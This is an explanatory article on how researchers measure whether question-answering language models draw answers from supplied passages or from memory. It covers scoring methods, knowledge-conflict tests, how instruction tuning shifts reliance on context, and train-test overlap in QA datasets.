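# Measuring whether language models answer from the passage or from memory: accuracy and reliance in question answering

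## Two sources for an answer, and two things to measure

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, usually a short one such as a name, a date or a place. Many of these systems now work in two steps. A search component, the retriever, picks a few passages that seem relevant from a collection of documents (Wikipedia, the web, a company's files). A language model, the reader, then takes the question and those passages and writes the answer. This arrangement is often called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

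Training on a very large body of text sets a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and many facts from that text are retained in them. A current model asked which country the United States fought in the First World War will answer "Germany" without being given a passage. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, distinguished parametric knowledge, which a model can state from its trained weights without a passage, from contextual knowledge, which is stated in the passage supplied with the question. They called the division of labour between the two "ambiguous and opaque". Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, still described how models use or ignore a passage as poorly understood.

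Researchers can't read facts directly from a model's weights, so they need a working test for parametric knowledge. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), which deals with conflicts in code generation, uses the simplest one. It defines parametric knowledge as whatever the model answers, true or false, when given only the question. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, use a narrower category, "known knowledge", for the questions a model answers correctly without a passage. Under either definition, the result may change when the question is reworded, because the model may answer differently.

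A model answers closed-book when it sees only the question, and open-book when it can also consult a text. The exam analogy comes from Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, who trained models of up to about 11 billion parameters to answer closed-book. Their best model scored 35.2% on a set of real search queries, against 41.5% for the best open-book system in their comparison. Closed-book accuracy tends to grow with model size. In one family of small models, *NanoKnow* (2026) found that it rose with size while the relative gain from adding a passage shrank.

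A knowledge conflict occurs when the passage and the model's parametric knowledge give different answers. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this conflict from two others, in which passages contradict one another or a model's own answers vary with the phrasing of the question. Only the conflict between passage and memory matters here.

Such conflicts are common. Facts change after a model's training ends, and *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) names updated information as a prevalent cause. Augenstein reports that in her group's experiments, a passage shifted models' answers less on facts that change often than on facts that never change, which is the reverse of what a user would want. A private document, such as a contract or a patient's file, was probably never in the training text, so a model that answers questions about it from memory is guessing. Retrieved pages can also be wrong or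 irrelevant. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found that retrieved text helped a great deal on obscure people and places but could hurt large models on famous ones, where the models' memory was good and the retrieved text sometimes misled them. Anyone deploying such a system therefore needs to know whether its answers depend on the passage or on memory, whichever they would prefer.

### Where the passage comes from

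Researchers study this on two types of test. In reading comprehension, the passage comes with the question and normally contains the answer. The best-known example is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers read a paragraph from Wikipedia, write up to five questions about it and highlight the words that answered each one, which produced 107,785 questions on 536 articles. For *NewsQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) wanted questions that did more than rephrase a sentence of the text. Their questioners saw only the headline and summary points of a CNN article, and other workers then looked for the answers in the full article. These workers agreed that 9.5% of the 119,633 questions had no answer there.

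In open-domain question answering, the question arrives alone and the system must find the evidence. Three datasets recur in this work:

- Natural Questions consists of real queries to Google. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, in *Natural Questions*, gave annotators each query with a Wikipedia page from the top search results, and asked them to mark a long answer (typically a paragraph) and a short one (typically a name or other entity) where the page had them.
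- TriviaQA contains about 95,000 questions by trivia enthusiasts. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, gathered the evidence afterwards, from Wikipedia and web searches.
- PopQA, which *When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced, has some 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, a database of facts. It covers famous and obscure subjects alike.

A gold passage is one that the dataset marks as containing the answer. A retrieved passage is whatever the retriever returned, and it may contain the answer, a different answer or nothing useful. Even a gold passage may lack the facts needed to answer the question. Joshi and colleagues kept any document in which the answer string appeared, and in a sample they checked, the documents contained the needed facts for 79.7% of questions with Wikipedia evidence and 75.4% with web evidence.

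The two types describe how an experimenter uses a question more than the question itself. Natural Questions originally supplied the page, and TriviaQA first appeared as a reading-comprehension set. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, made open versions of both by discarding the documents and keeping only the questions and answer strings. They did the same to SQuAD, with odder results, because people who write questions while looking at a paragraph tend to rely on it. SQuAD has a question about which other AAA club "chose to simplify the divide", and NewsQA has "When were the findings published?" No amount of training would let a model answer the NewsQA question without the article. Shaier and colleagues therefore separate questions about the world from questions about a particular text, and use only the first kind to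 test what a model knows.

How often memory conflicts with the passage also depends on the dataset. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) compared models' closed-book answers with the answers in unaltered passages. For Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, the two conflicted on 82% of NewsQA questions, 67% of SQuAD, 54% of Natural Questions and 33% of TriviaQA. For Mixtral-8x7B, the largest model in the comparison, the TriviaQA figure was 15%. Those models are old, and today's would probably conflict even less on trivia. When memory and passage mostly agree, a correct answer could have come from either.

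In open-domain tests, a wrong answer may come from the retriever or the reader. To isolate the reader, Longpre and colleagues bypassed the retriever at test time and gave the model a gold passage or an altered copy of it.

### Scoring a short answer

Most of these datasets take their scoring from SQuAD. The first score is exact match (EM). A program normalises the model's answer and each reference answer by converting them to lower case, deleting punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and reducing repeated spaces to one. The score is 1 if the model's normalised answer equals any of the normalised references, and 0 otherwise.

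The second score, token F1, gives partial credit. It treats both strings as bags of words and counts the words they share. Precision *P* is the shared words divided by the words in the model's answer; recall *R* is the shared words divided by the words in the reference. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose the reference is "Germany" and the model writes "The US fought Germany." Normalisation turns the answer into "us fought germany", which does not equal "germany", so EM is 0. One of the answer's three words is in the reference, so *P* = 1/3. The answer contains the reference's only word, so *R* = 1. F1 is therefore (2 × 1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5. When a question has several references, the program keeps the highest F1. The dataset's score is the average over questions.

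The correct answer above scores 0 by EM and 0.5 by F1. People lose points this way too. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one set of human answers to SQuAD against the others and got 77.0% EM and 86.8% F1. The answers lost points mostly because annotators disagreed about where an answer begins and ends. One wrote "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough", a pair that scores 0 by EM and 0.67 by F1. Language models lose more points because they tend to answer in full sentences. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) tested one model on long conversations and changed only the prompt that asked for the answer, which raised average F1 from 18.7% to 52.9%.

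Aliases are a bigger problem than long phrasings because they may share no words with the reference. For example, "the German Empire" scores zero against "Germany" on both measures. TriviaQA reduces this problem by accepting an entity's Wikipedia aliases. PopQA addresses long phrasings by counting an answer as correct if it contains a reference. This gives credit to full-sentence answers, but it is risky when there are two candidate answers, because a reply such as "The passage says Taiwan, but the US fought Germany" would match either one.

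Errors in exact-match scoring are large enough to change how systems rank. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023), people checked the answers of 12 systems to 301 Natural Questions items. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. With some example answers in its prompt, the same model scored 33.9% by exact match, far behind the leader's 53.2%, but came first by human judgement, with 75.8%. Exact match had marked some correct answers wrong, such as "Jicheng", a former name of Beijing, because the list of accepted answers had only "Peking".

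For this reason, many evaluations now add a model judge, a second language model that receives the question, the reference and the answer, and labels the answer correct or incorrect. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared each method's scores with human verdicts on 1,288 answers from four reading-comprehension datasets. The average correlation with the human verdicts was 0.22 for EM, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best of three judges.

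A model used as a judge may also grade from memory instead of from the reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced reference answers with wrong ones and asked judges to grade strictly against the replacements. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, largely because it rejected answers that matched the false reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so a strong recent judge may be safe enough. It still needs checking before anyone uses it on a test with deliberately false passages, because the reference answers there can contradict its memory.

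### Accuracy and reliance

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the reference answer under the chosen scoring method, regardless of where the answers came from. Reliance is how far the model's answer depends on the supplied passage. Accuracy can be measured in a single run, but measuring reliance takes at least two, with the passage changed in the second, to see how the answer changes.

Longpre and colleagues illustrate the difference with the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?" The original passage reports that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. In the altered copy a program has put Taiwan wherever the passage had Germany. If the reference answer stays "Germany", the true one, there are four possibilities:

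| | The answer depends on the passage | The answer comes from memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | Given the original passage, the model answers "Germany"; given the altered one, it switches to "Taiwan". | The model answers "Germany" and keeps to it when the passage says Taiwan. |
| **Wrong** | Given the altered passage, the model answers "Taiwan". | The model picked up an error in training and answers "Japan", whichever passage it gets. |

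The rows differ in accuracy and the columns in reliance. The two cells on the left can describe the same model following a good passage and a bad one. The top-right cell describes the model that answers "Germany" both times in Longpre and colleagues' example. That behaviour is better for a history student, but it would be a failure if the passage were a correction issued last week.

Which answers count as right depends on the reference researchers choose. Longpre and colleagues make "Taiwan" the reference for the altered passage, so a model that switches to "Taiwan" scores a point and a model that still answers "Germany" loses one. An accuracy figure for altered passages means little unless the reference is stated.

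Reliance is also a matter of degree. A model may follow the passage on questions about obscure topics and its memory on questions about famous ones, so reliance is measured as a rate over many questions. An answer can also depend on the passage without agreeing with it. When Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with a different one, the change often led the models they tested to give a third answer, neither the original nor the substitute, to questions they had previously answered correctly.

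## Why a correct answer does not show which source was used

When the passage and the model's memory agree, a correct answer could have come from either. Adding up correct answers over a whole dataset doesn't remove this ambiguity, as a short formula shows.

Let *k* be the model's closed-book accuracy, *c* the share of passages whose answer is right, and *r* the probability that the model takes the passage's answer. With probability 1 − *r* it answers from memory. Suppose that the model reads passages perfectly, and that its choice of source is unrelated to which source is right. Then

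$$\text{accuracy} = rc + (1 - r)k = k + r(c - k)$$

More reliance raises accuracy only when *c* exceeds *k*, that is, when the passages are right more often than the model's memory. For a model that knows 60% of the answers, the formula gives these accuracies:

| Passages that are right | No reliance (*r* = 0) | Half (*r* = 0.5) | Full reliance (*r* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
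| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 60% | 50% | 40% |

In the middle row, accuracy is 60% however much the model relies on the passages. In the bottom row, accuracy is highest when the model ignores them.

Given *k* and *c*, one could in principle calculate reliance as *r* = (accuracy − *k*) / (*c* − *k*). But when *c* and *k* are close, a small change in accuracy changes *r* a lot. With *k* = 80% and *c* = 85%, an accuracy of 82% gives *r* = 0.4 and an accuracy of 83% gives *r* = 0.6. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of an accuracy in that range is about 1.2 points, so chance alone could produce the difference. The problem gets worse as models improve, because *k* moves closer to *c* on any dataset of well-known facts.

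People who build retrieval systems usually assume that *c* exceeds *k*. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) state this assumption in *Establishing Knowledge Preference in Language Models*, writing that retrieved text is generally helpful and that otherwise there would be no need to retrieve it. They still measure preference for the passage separately from accuracy. They report EM and F1 on all the questions, then count how often the model correctly updates its answer on the questions where the passage contradicts the model's own answer.

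### Where the formula breaks down

Models can also misread passages. If *g* is the chance that a model extracts the right answer from a correct passage, the first term becomes *rcg*, and more reliance helps only when *cg* exceeds *k*. *Decide Then Retrieve* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition to decide whether a system should search. Its version assumes that a wrong passage always leads to a wrong answer, so it doesn't cover a model that rejects a bad passage and answers from memory. In one of the paper's tests, adding three retrieved passages lowered Qwen2.5-72B's exact match score on the WebQuestions dataset from 25.4% to 22.9%. F1 rose from 39.6% to 41.0%, so part of the drop in exact match may come from differences in wording.

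Models also give answers that match neither the passage nor their memory, as Longpre and colleagues found with altered passages. A model may refuse to answer, or blend the two sources into an answer that neither supports. The two probabilities in the formula then no longer add up to one, and a drop in accuracy could mean less use of the passage, less use of memory, or both. A passage that doesn't contain the answer may also help, by prompting the model to recall a fact that it failed to recall without the passage.

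The assumption about the choice of source matters most. It fails if, for instance, a model uses memory mainly for famous subjects, which it knows better. To allow for this, let *r<sub>i</sub>* be the model's reliance on question *i*, let *c<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the passage is right on that question and 0 if not, and let *k<sub>i</sub>* be the same for memory. With *r*, *c* and *k* now standing for averages over the questions, accuracy gains a term:

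$$\text{accuracy} = k + r(c - k) + \mathrm{Cov}(r_i,\; c_i - k_i)$$

The covariance is positive when the model relies on the passage mainly where the passage is better than its memory, and negative when it relies on the passage mainly where its memory is better.

How a model chooses between the passage and its memory can change its accuracy considerably. Suppose the passages and memory are each right on 80 of 100 questions, and their errors are independent. Both sources are right on 64 questions, only the passage on 16, only memory on another 16, and neither on 4. A model that chooses at random scores 80% on average, one that always picks the better source scores 96%, and one that always picks the worse source scores 64%. Even a score of 96% doesn't show how much the model relies on the passages. It must have used the passage on 16 questions and memory on another 16, but on the remaining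 68 either source gives the same score, so it may have taken anywhere from 16% to 84% of its answers from the passages.

A model gains less from choosing between the passage and its memory when both are wrong on the same questions. If both are wrong on the same 20 questions out of 100, no method of choosing between them can score above 80%. Such overlap is likely when the passages come from Wikipedia, since most models train on Wikipedia too.

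Overall accuracy can also stay level while individual answers change. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that text irrelevant to the task changes models' answers to particular questions in ways that overall accuracy does not show.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, each with a gold passage that contains the right answer. Model A knows 80 of the answers and ignores the passages, so it gets 80 right. Model B knows only 20, but takes the answer from the passage on 80 questions, which include the 20 it knows. On the remaining 20 it misses the answer in the passage and has nothing in memory to fall back on. It also gets 80 right. (If B's known answers were spread evenly over the questions, it would get 4 of the last 20 from memory and score 84%, as the simple formula predicts.)

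Now a program replaces the answer in every passage with a substitute, as in Longpre and colleagues' test. If A still answers from memory and B still answers from the passage, A gives 80 original answers and no substitutes, while B gives 80 substitutes and no original answers.

Removing the passages would also separate A from B, since A would still score 80% and B only 20%. But that measures what the models know. Consider a model C that knows as much as A and uses passages as B does:

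| Model | Right answers, no passage | Right answers, gold passage | Original answers, substituted passage | Substitutes, substituted passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

A and C have identical scores until someone alters the passages.

### Reliance can fall while accuracy rises

Accuracy and reliance also diverge during training. The best-known evidence concerns instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on example requests paired with good responses so that it does what users ask. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that this training increases models' use of supplied texts only at first, even though many of the example requests include a text to work from.

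They tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B) on three public collections of instructions, called TULU, Alpaca and UltraChat. Every 50 training steps they ran two kinds of test. The first was the average score on four standard benchmarks, covering mathematics, general facts, scientific reasoning and, in the form of SQuAD, reading comprehension. The second was a group of conflict tests:

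- 400 questions on invented world events. In one passage an earthquake destroys Kabul in 2030 and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat.
- Biographies of 500 real people with names or achievements swapped, so that Enrico Fermi paints the Mona Lisa.
- Famous sayings that the model must finish with the wrong word, for example ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy".

A model scored on a conflict test if its output contained the answer that the passage or instruction called for.

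During training on TULU, Llama2-7B's reliance on the passage in these tests rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. On the invented world events, it rose from 40% to almost 90%, then gradually declined. The average benchmark score kept rising long after reliance had begun to drop, and on the sayings, reliance peaked well before the model had gone through the training data once. Goyal and colleagues call this pattern context-parametric inversion. It appeared in all three model families and all three collections, even when the model was instructed to answer only from the input.

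In one run, Llama2-7B was tuned on SQuAD, which looks like pure practice in reading. As its accuracy on SQuAD test questions rose, the model at first became more likely to answer with a false capital city given in a passage, then less likely. Someone watching only the SQuAD score would have concluded that the model was getting better at using passages.

### Why the passage loses its pull

Goyal and colleagues first tested two simpler explanations. To check whether the model had memorised more facts that contradicted the test passages, they removed the roughly 5% of Alpaca examples that named countries or capitals, but reliance on passages about capitals still dropped. To check whether the collections contained too many requests for plain recall, with no text attached, they trained only on the roughly 30% of Alpaca examples that include a text, and saw the same rise and fall.

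Their own explanation is that the text is essential in only some examples, such as ranking players by a table of scores. In others, it repeats what the model already has in memory, as when a question about which country Lionel Messi plays for comes with an overview of his career. In terms of the formula, memory and passage are both right on such an example, so *c* − *k* is zero and using the passage gives the model no advantage.

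Early in training, the model makes large errors on examples where the text is essential. These errors dominate the updates to its weights, so it learns to attend to the text. Once they have shrunk, examples whose text repeats what the model already knows have more influence on the updates. The model can reduce its remaining error on these examples by drawing on memory, so its attention moves back from the text to the subject of the question.

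Goyal and colleagues proved that this can happen in a transformer (the standard design of language models) with a single layer. Let *p*<sub>passage</sub> and *p*<sub>memory</sub> be the probabilities that the model assigns to the two competing answers on a conflict question, and let *M<sub>t</sub>* be the passage's share after *t* training steps:

$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{passage}}}{p_{\text{passage}} + p_{\text{memory}}}$$

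Under the proof's assumptions, some learning rate makes *M*<sub>1</sub> greater than both *M*<sub>0</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub>, so reliance rises on the first step and falls on the second. The assumptions are strong, since the model reads at most three tokens, only its attention weights change, and essential texts make up at least half of the examples. The proof shows that this mechanism is possible, but the case that it operates in real models depends on a filtering experiment.

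That experiment removed the 25% of examples whose responses the model could best predict without the text. After this filtering, reliance barely dropped with Alpaca and did not drop at all with SQuAD. This is good evidence that the redundant examples are responsible for the drop, though the filtered Alpaca data also gave lower benchmark scores.

Other remedies also had drawbacks. Training on additional questions with substituted passages, equal to 10% of Alpaca, made the model follow the altered biographies more often but did not help with the sayings. It also lowered SQuAD accuracy from 76% to 62%. This drop would be surprising if the model had simply learned to trust passages, because SQuAD passages are correct. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the added examples discouraged answers that agree with known facts.

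### Later evidence on instruction tuning

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, found a related loss without any knowledge conflict. They hid a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asked models to retrieve it. Most of the eight open models did worse after instruction tuning but improved when the prompt left out the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Llama-2-13B-Chat recalled 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it, so the tuned models could evidently still find the sentence. Wang and colleagues suspect that training examples the model can answer without the text also contribute to the loss.

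Newer models give a mixed picture. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters before and after instruction tuning. They gave each one a false fact, either as a bare sentence ("Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball") or as a short, coherent passage with supporting detail. These are the shares of prompts on which each model followed the false fact:

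| Model | Bare sentence, before tuning | Bare sentence, after | Coherent passage, before | Coherent passage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The results on the bare sentences support Goyal and colleagues' finding that tuning can lower reliance. On the coherent passages, which are closer to the texts Goyal and colleagues used, the drop nearly disappears for two of the three models. Neither comparison can show whether reliance rises and then falls, because Pandere and colleagues measured it only at the start and end of tuning.

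Two other comparisons of models before and after tuning agree with the results for bare sentences. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that untuned models were generally at least as likely as tuned ones to follow a contradictory text, with exceptions among the smallest models. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), added context lowered the accuracy of three untuned models by 25.5%, 31.9% and 13.5%, and that of their tuned versions by 15.3%, 9.5% and 4.5%. When a text is misleading, a model that relies on it less is more accurate, as in the bottom row of the first table.

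*Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) comes closest to a failed replication of Goyal and colleagues' result. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein tuned Llama-3.2-1B and tracked its performance on Goyal and colleagues' test data. The share of answers that matched the passage stayed between about 80% and 90% throughout, with no clear inversion. However, they used a smaller model and different training data, and they were studying which passages a model follows. During the first stage of tuning, models became more likely to follow passages that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. Average reliance on passages can therefore stay level while a model becomes more selective about which ones it follows.

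### Changing one without the other

The content of the training examples probably explains part of this disagreement. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same instructions, one with relevant texts attached and one without. The copies averaged 68.4% and 68.2% on seven general benchmarks. On questions whose passages contradict the facts, the copy trained with texts gave the passage's answer 72.3% of the time, and the other copy did so 60.7% of the time. But on Natural Questions with ordinary passages, the copy trained with texts scored lower, at 46.2% compared with 48.0%. Anyone choosing between the copies by Natural Questions accuracy would have picked the one that relied less on passages. Two other base models improved on both tests when trained with texts.

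Training can also make models rely too heavily on the documents they are given. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, tuned models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each with eight documents attached, and varied how many of the documents came from the question's own field. Models trained with more relevant documents were more accurate when the test documents supported the right answer, but less accurate when the documents were misleading or absent. This fits Goyal and colleagues' account, in which a model learns to rely on whichever source makes the training answers easier to predict. That source was memory when the training texts repeated known facts, and the documents when they supplied useful information.

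Gupta and Gupta (2026) separate accuracy from reliance most clearly, in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*. They trained copies of one small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, in nine ways. To measure reliance, they picked 1,089 questions that the model answered correctly from memory and supplied false passages. They then divided the number of answers that matched the passage by the number that matched either the passage or memory.

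GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those with the higher reward. With token F1 as the reward, it raised F1 from 44.2% to 56.3% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. Reliance rose from 55.8% to 56.9%, and its average gain over four repeated runs was only 0.6 points. In a model with 3 billion parameters, F1 rose by 10.4 points but reliance did not increase.

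Another method, DPO, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and here it had the opposite effect. Reliance rose from 58.6% to 96.4% on ConFiQA, the conflict dataset that the training pairs came from, while F1 on HotpotQA barely changed, from 44.2% to 44.4%. The gain was much smaller on the 1,089 questions, where reliance reached 64.6%. Gupta and Gupta scored answers by searching for strings, and the results agreed only moderately with a model judge. By the judge's labels, the share of ConFiQA answers that followed the passage rose from 46% to 70%.

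## What happens when the passage is removed or replaced

The simplest way to find out whether a passage matters is to ask the same question without it and compare the scores. The scores will match if the model answers from memory even when it has the passage, like model A. They will also match if the model uses the passage when it has one but gets as many questions right from memory, like model C.

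Some researchers delete the passage, while others replace it with a random or irrelevant one, which keeps the layout of the prompt the same. Training a model without passages shows how many of a dataset's questions can be answered without reading them, while taking the passages away from a model that has already been trained shows how much that model depends on them.

### Reading comprehension

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models on damaged copies of five datasets. For the question-only copies, they replaced the text of each passage with random words, leaving the candidate answers scattered among them. For the passage-only copies, they kept each passage and its answer but attached a random question. These are some of the scores:

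| Dataset | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (exact match) | 70.7% | 0.6% | 10.9% |
| CNN news articles | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What (news) | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |

All of these except SQuAD are fill-in-the-blank tests. In the Children's Book Test, the model reads 20 sentences of a story and chooses which of ten words is missing from the 21st, so guessing would score 10%. A model that sees only the 21st sentence answers half of the questions correctly. When the missing word was a verb, a simpler model scored 55.7% with that sentence alone and 52.5% with the story as well, presumably because the grammar of a sentence narrows down which verbs fit.

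The CNN dataset replaces people's names with anonymous markers, so remembering facts about those people doesn't help. Who-did-What keeps the names, and Kaushik and Lipton suspect that their models memorised facts about particular people.

SQuAD comes out best, and the paper calls it unusually carefully designed. But the 0.6% comes from a model that could answer only by selecting words from its passage, and the passage was gibberish. The result therefore doesn't show how often a language model with a large store of facts could answer without the real passage.

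Shaier and colleagues had two annotators review 100 SQuAD questions, and the annotators judged 69% of them answerable without the paragraph, meaning that the question makes sense on its own and has a definite answer that a sufficiently well-informed reader could give. A particular model may still be unable to give it. Without the paragraphs, GPT-4 scored 8.7% by exact match and GPT-3.5 scored 0.3%.

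Exact match makes those scores too low. The annotators read 100 of GPT-3.5's replies and found that 28% did answer the question. GPT-4 scored only 13.4% even with the paragraph, which by this measure raised its score by less than 5 points. T5-base, a much smaller model that Shaier and colleagues had trained to give answers in SQuAD's format, rose from 0.9% without the paragraph to 78.4% with it. GPT-4's small gain is not good evidence that it ignored the paragraphs. Before comparing scores with and without a passage, researchers need to check that the scoring method counts right answers as correct in both conditions.

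The answer format can also raise a no-passage score. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested four open models from the OLMo family without passages. They scored 2.4% to 5.8% on SQuAD and 2.8% to 9.3% on HotpotQA. On SQuAD 2.0, a later version with added questions that the paragraph doesn't answer, they scored 52% to 56%. The prompt allowed the reply "unanswerable", which is the right answer to the added questions, so refusing to answer probably accounts for most of the difference. On BoolQ, whose answers are all yes or no, the same models scored 36% to 61%, and random guessing would score about 50%.

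For multiple-choice questions there is a standard correction for guessing. If a model's accuracy is *a* and each question has *n* options, the share of answers it knows is roughly

$$k = \frac{a - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

*CLADE* (2026) applies this correction for guessing to a small model that had to pick the right disease for a drug from five options. On facts missing from the drug's Wikipedia article, the model was right 25.1% of the time, which the correction reduces to 6.4%. Shaier and colleagues report no-passage scores of 45.3% to 56.4% for six models on SciQ, a set of four-option science exam questions. The correction lowers these scores to between 27% and 42%. The formula assumes that a model guesses evenly among the options when it can't recall the answer, so the corrected score is too high for a model that can rule out an implausible option.

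Removing the passage is uninformative for questions that can't be answered without it. *SpecRead* (2026), a benchmark on hardware specifications, removed the specification from a sample of 60 questions. Accuracy fell to 0% on one type of question and to 30% on another, where three of the ten sampled questions were easy enough to answer from memory or by guessing. Two other types required the model to find a contradiction planted in the specification, or to judge whether a circuit's code matched it. Neither is possible without the specification, so *SpecRead* draws no conclusion from the scores on them.

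Questions about recent events avoid this problem, because they make sense without the passage but the model can't have learned the answers in training. *OKBench* (2025) generates questions from fresh news stories. People guessed only 10% of the answers before reading the article. Given the article, models with more than about 3 or 4 billion parameters answered nearly all of the questions correctly. When the no-passage score is that low, a correct answer almost certainly came from the passage. This advantage lasts only until the next generation of models is trained on the same news, whereas questions about invented people and places don't go out of date.

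### Open-domain questions

On open-domain datasets, the no-passage score is closed-book accuracy, and it is much higher. The 2020 figures below come from Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel's *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, and the others from Fan, Hao and colleagues' *Beyond Math and Code* (2026).

| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
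| BART-large (2020) | 26.5% | 26.7% | – |
| T5, 11 billion parameters (2020) | 36.6% | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 57.8% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.8% | 52.3% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.9% | 63.8% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.9% | 74.7% | 32.0% |

The two papers score answers slightly differently, so only large differences between their results are informative. Still, Llama-3.1-8B can answer about three quarters of TriviaQA questions from memory, and the largest current models can almost certainly answer more. On HotpotQA, where the answer depends on several facts, the four newer models scored between 8% and 19% by exact match.

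The passages for these datasets usually come from Wikipedia. *Model What Matters* (2026), for example, searches a 2018 snapshot of about 5 million articles. Its test sets have 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, 11,313 from TriviaQA and 14,267 from PopQA, so the standard error of each score is below one point.

A closed-book score may also understate what is stored in a model's weights, because a model that fails to answer a question without a passage may still have the answer in memory. Fan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for correct answers and for sentences whose subject and object often appear together in Wikipedia. With still no text to consult, Llama-3.1-8B's score on Natural Questions rose from 44.9% to 53.1%, and OLMo-2-13B's rose by 15.4 points. The training questions included some from Natural Questions, so part of the gain there could come from practice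 on similar questions. But OLMo-2-13B also gained 12.2 points on PopQA, which was not in the training pool. Much of the gain probably came from getting the model to state facts it already had.

### Questions the model has already seen

Practice on similar questions matters more than one might expect. Lewis and colleagues compared the test and training questions in three open-domain datasets. They matched the answers automatically. For 1,000 questions from each test set, annotators searched up to 50 training questions with similar answers for a paraphrase. In Natural Questions, 63.6% of test answers also appeared in the training set, and 32.5% of test questions had a near-duplicate there. For TriviaQA, the figures were 71.7% and 33.6%. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" is nearly identical to the training question "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

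They then split the scores on Natural Questions by type of overlap:

| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder, with retrieved passages | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| T5-11B, closed-book | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| BART, closed-book | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Copying the answer of the most similar training question | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

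The program in the last row uses neither passages nor factual knowledge, yet it does as well as BART. On the repeated questions, the closed-book T5 beat the system with passages by 6 points. The system with passages leads overall only because it does about 25 points better on new questions. T5 is also a much larger model, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. But it suggests that the overall gain of 15 points understates how useful passages are on new questions, and that some of the right answers from the system with passages came from memorised question-answer pairs.

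Most current models answer these questions without special training on the datasets, but they may still have seen them in their general training text, since the datasets have been online for years. *NanoKnow* addresses this by using models whose whole training corpus is public. It separates questions whose answers occur in the corpus from those whose answers don't, then compares closed-book and open-book accuracy on the two groups.

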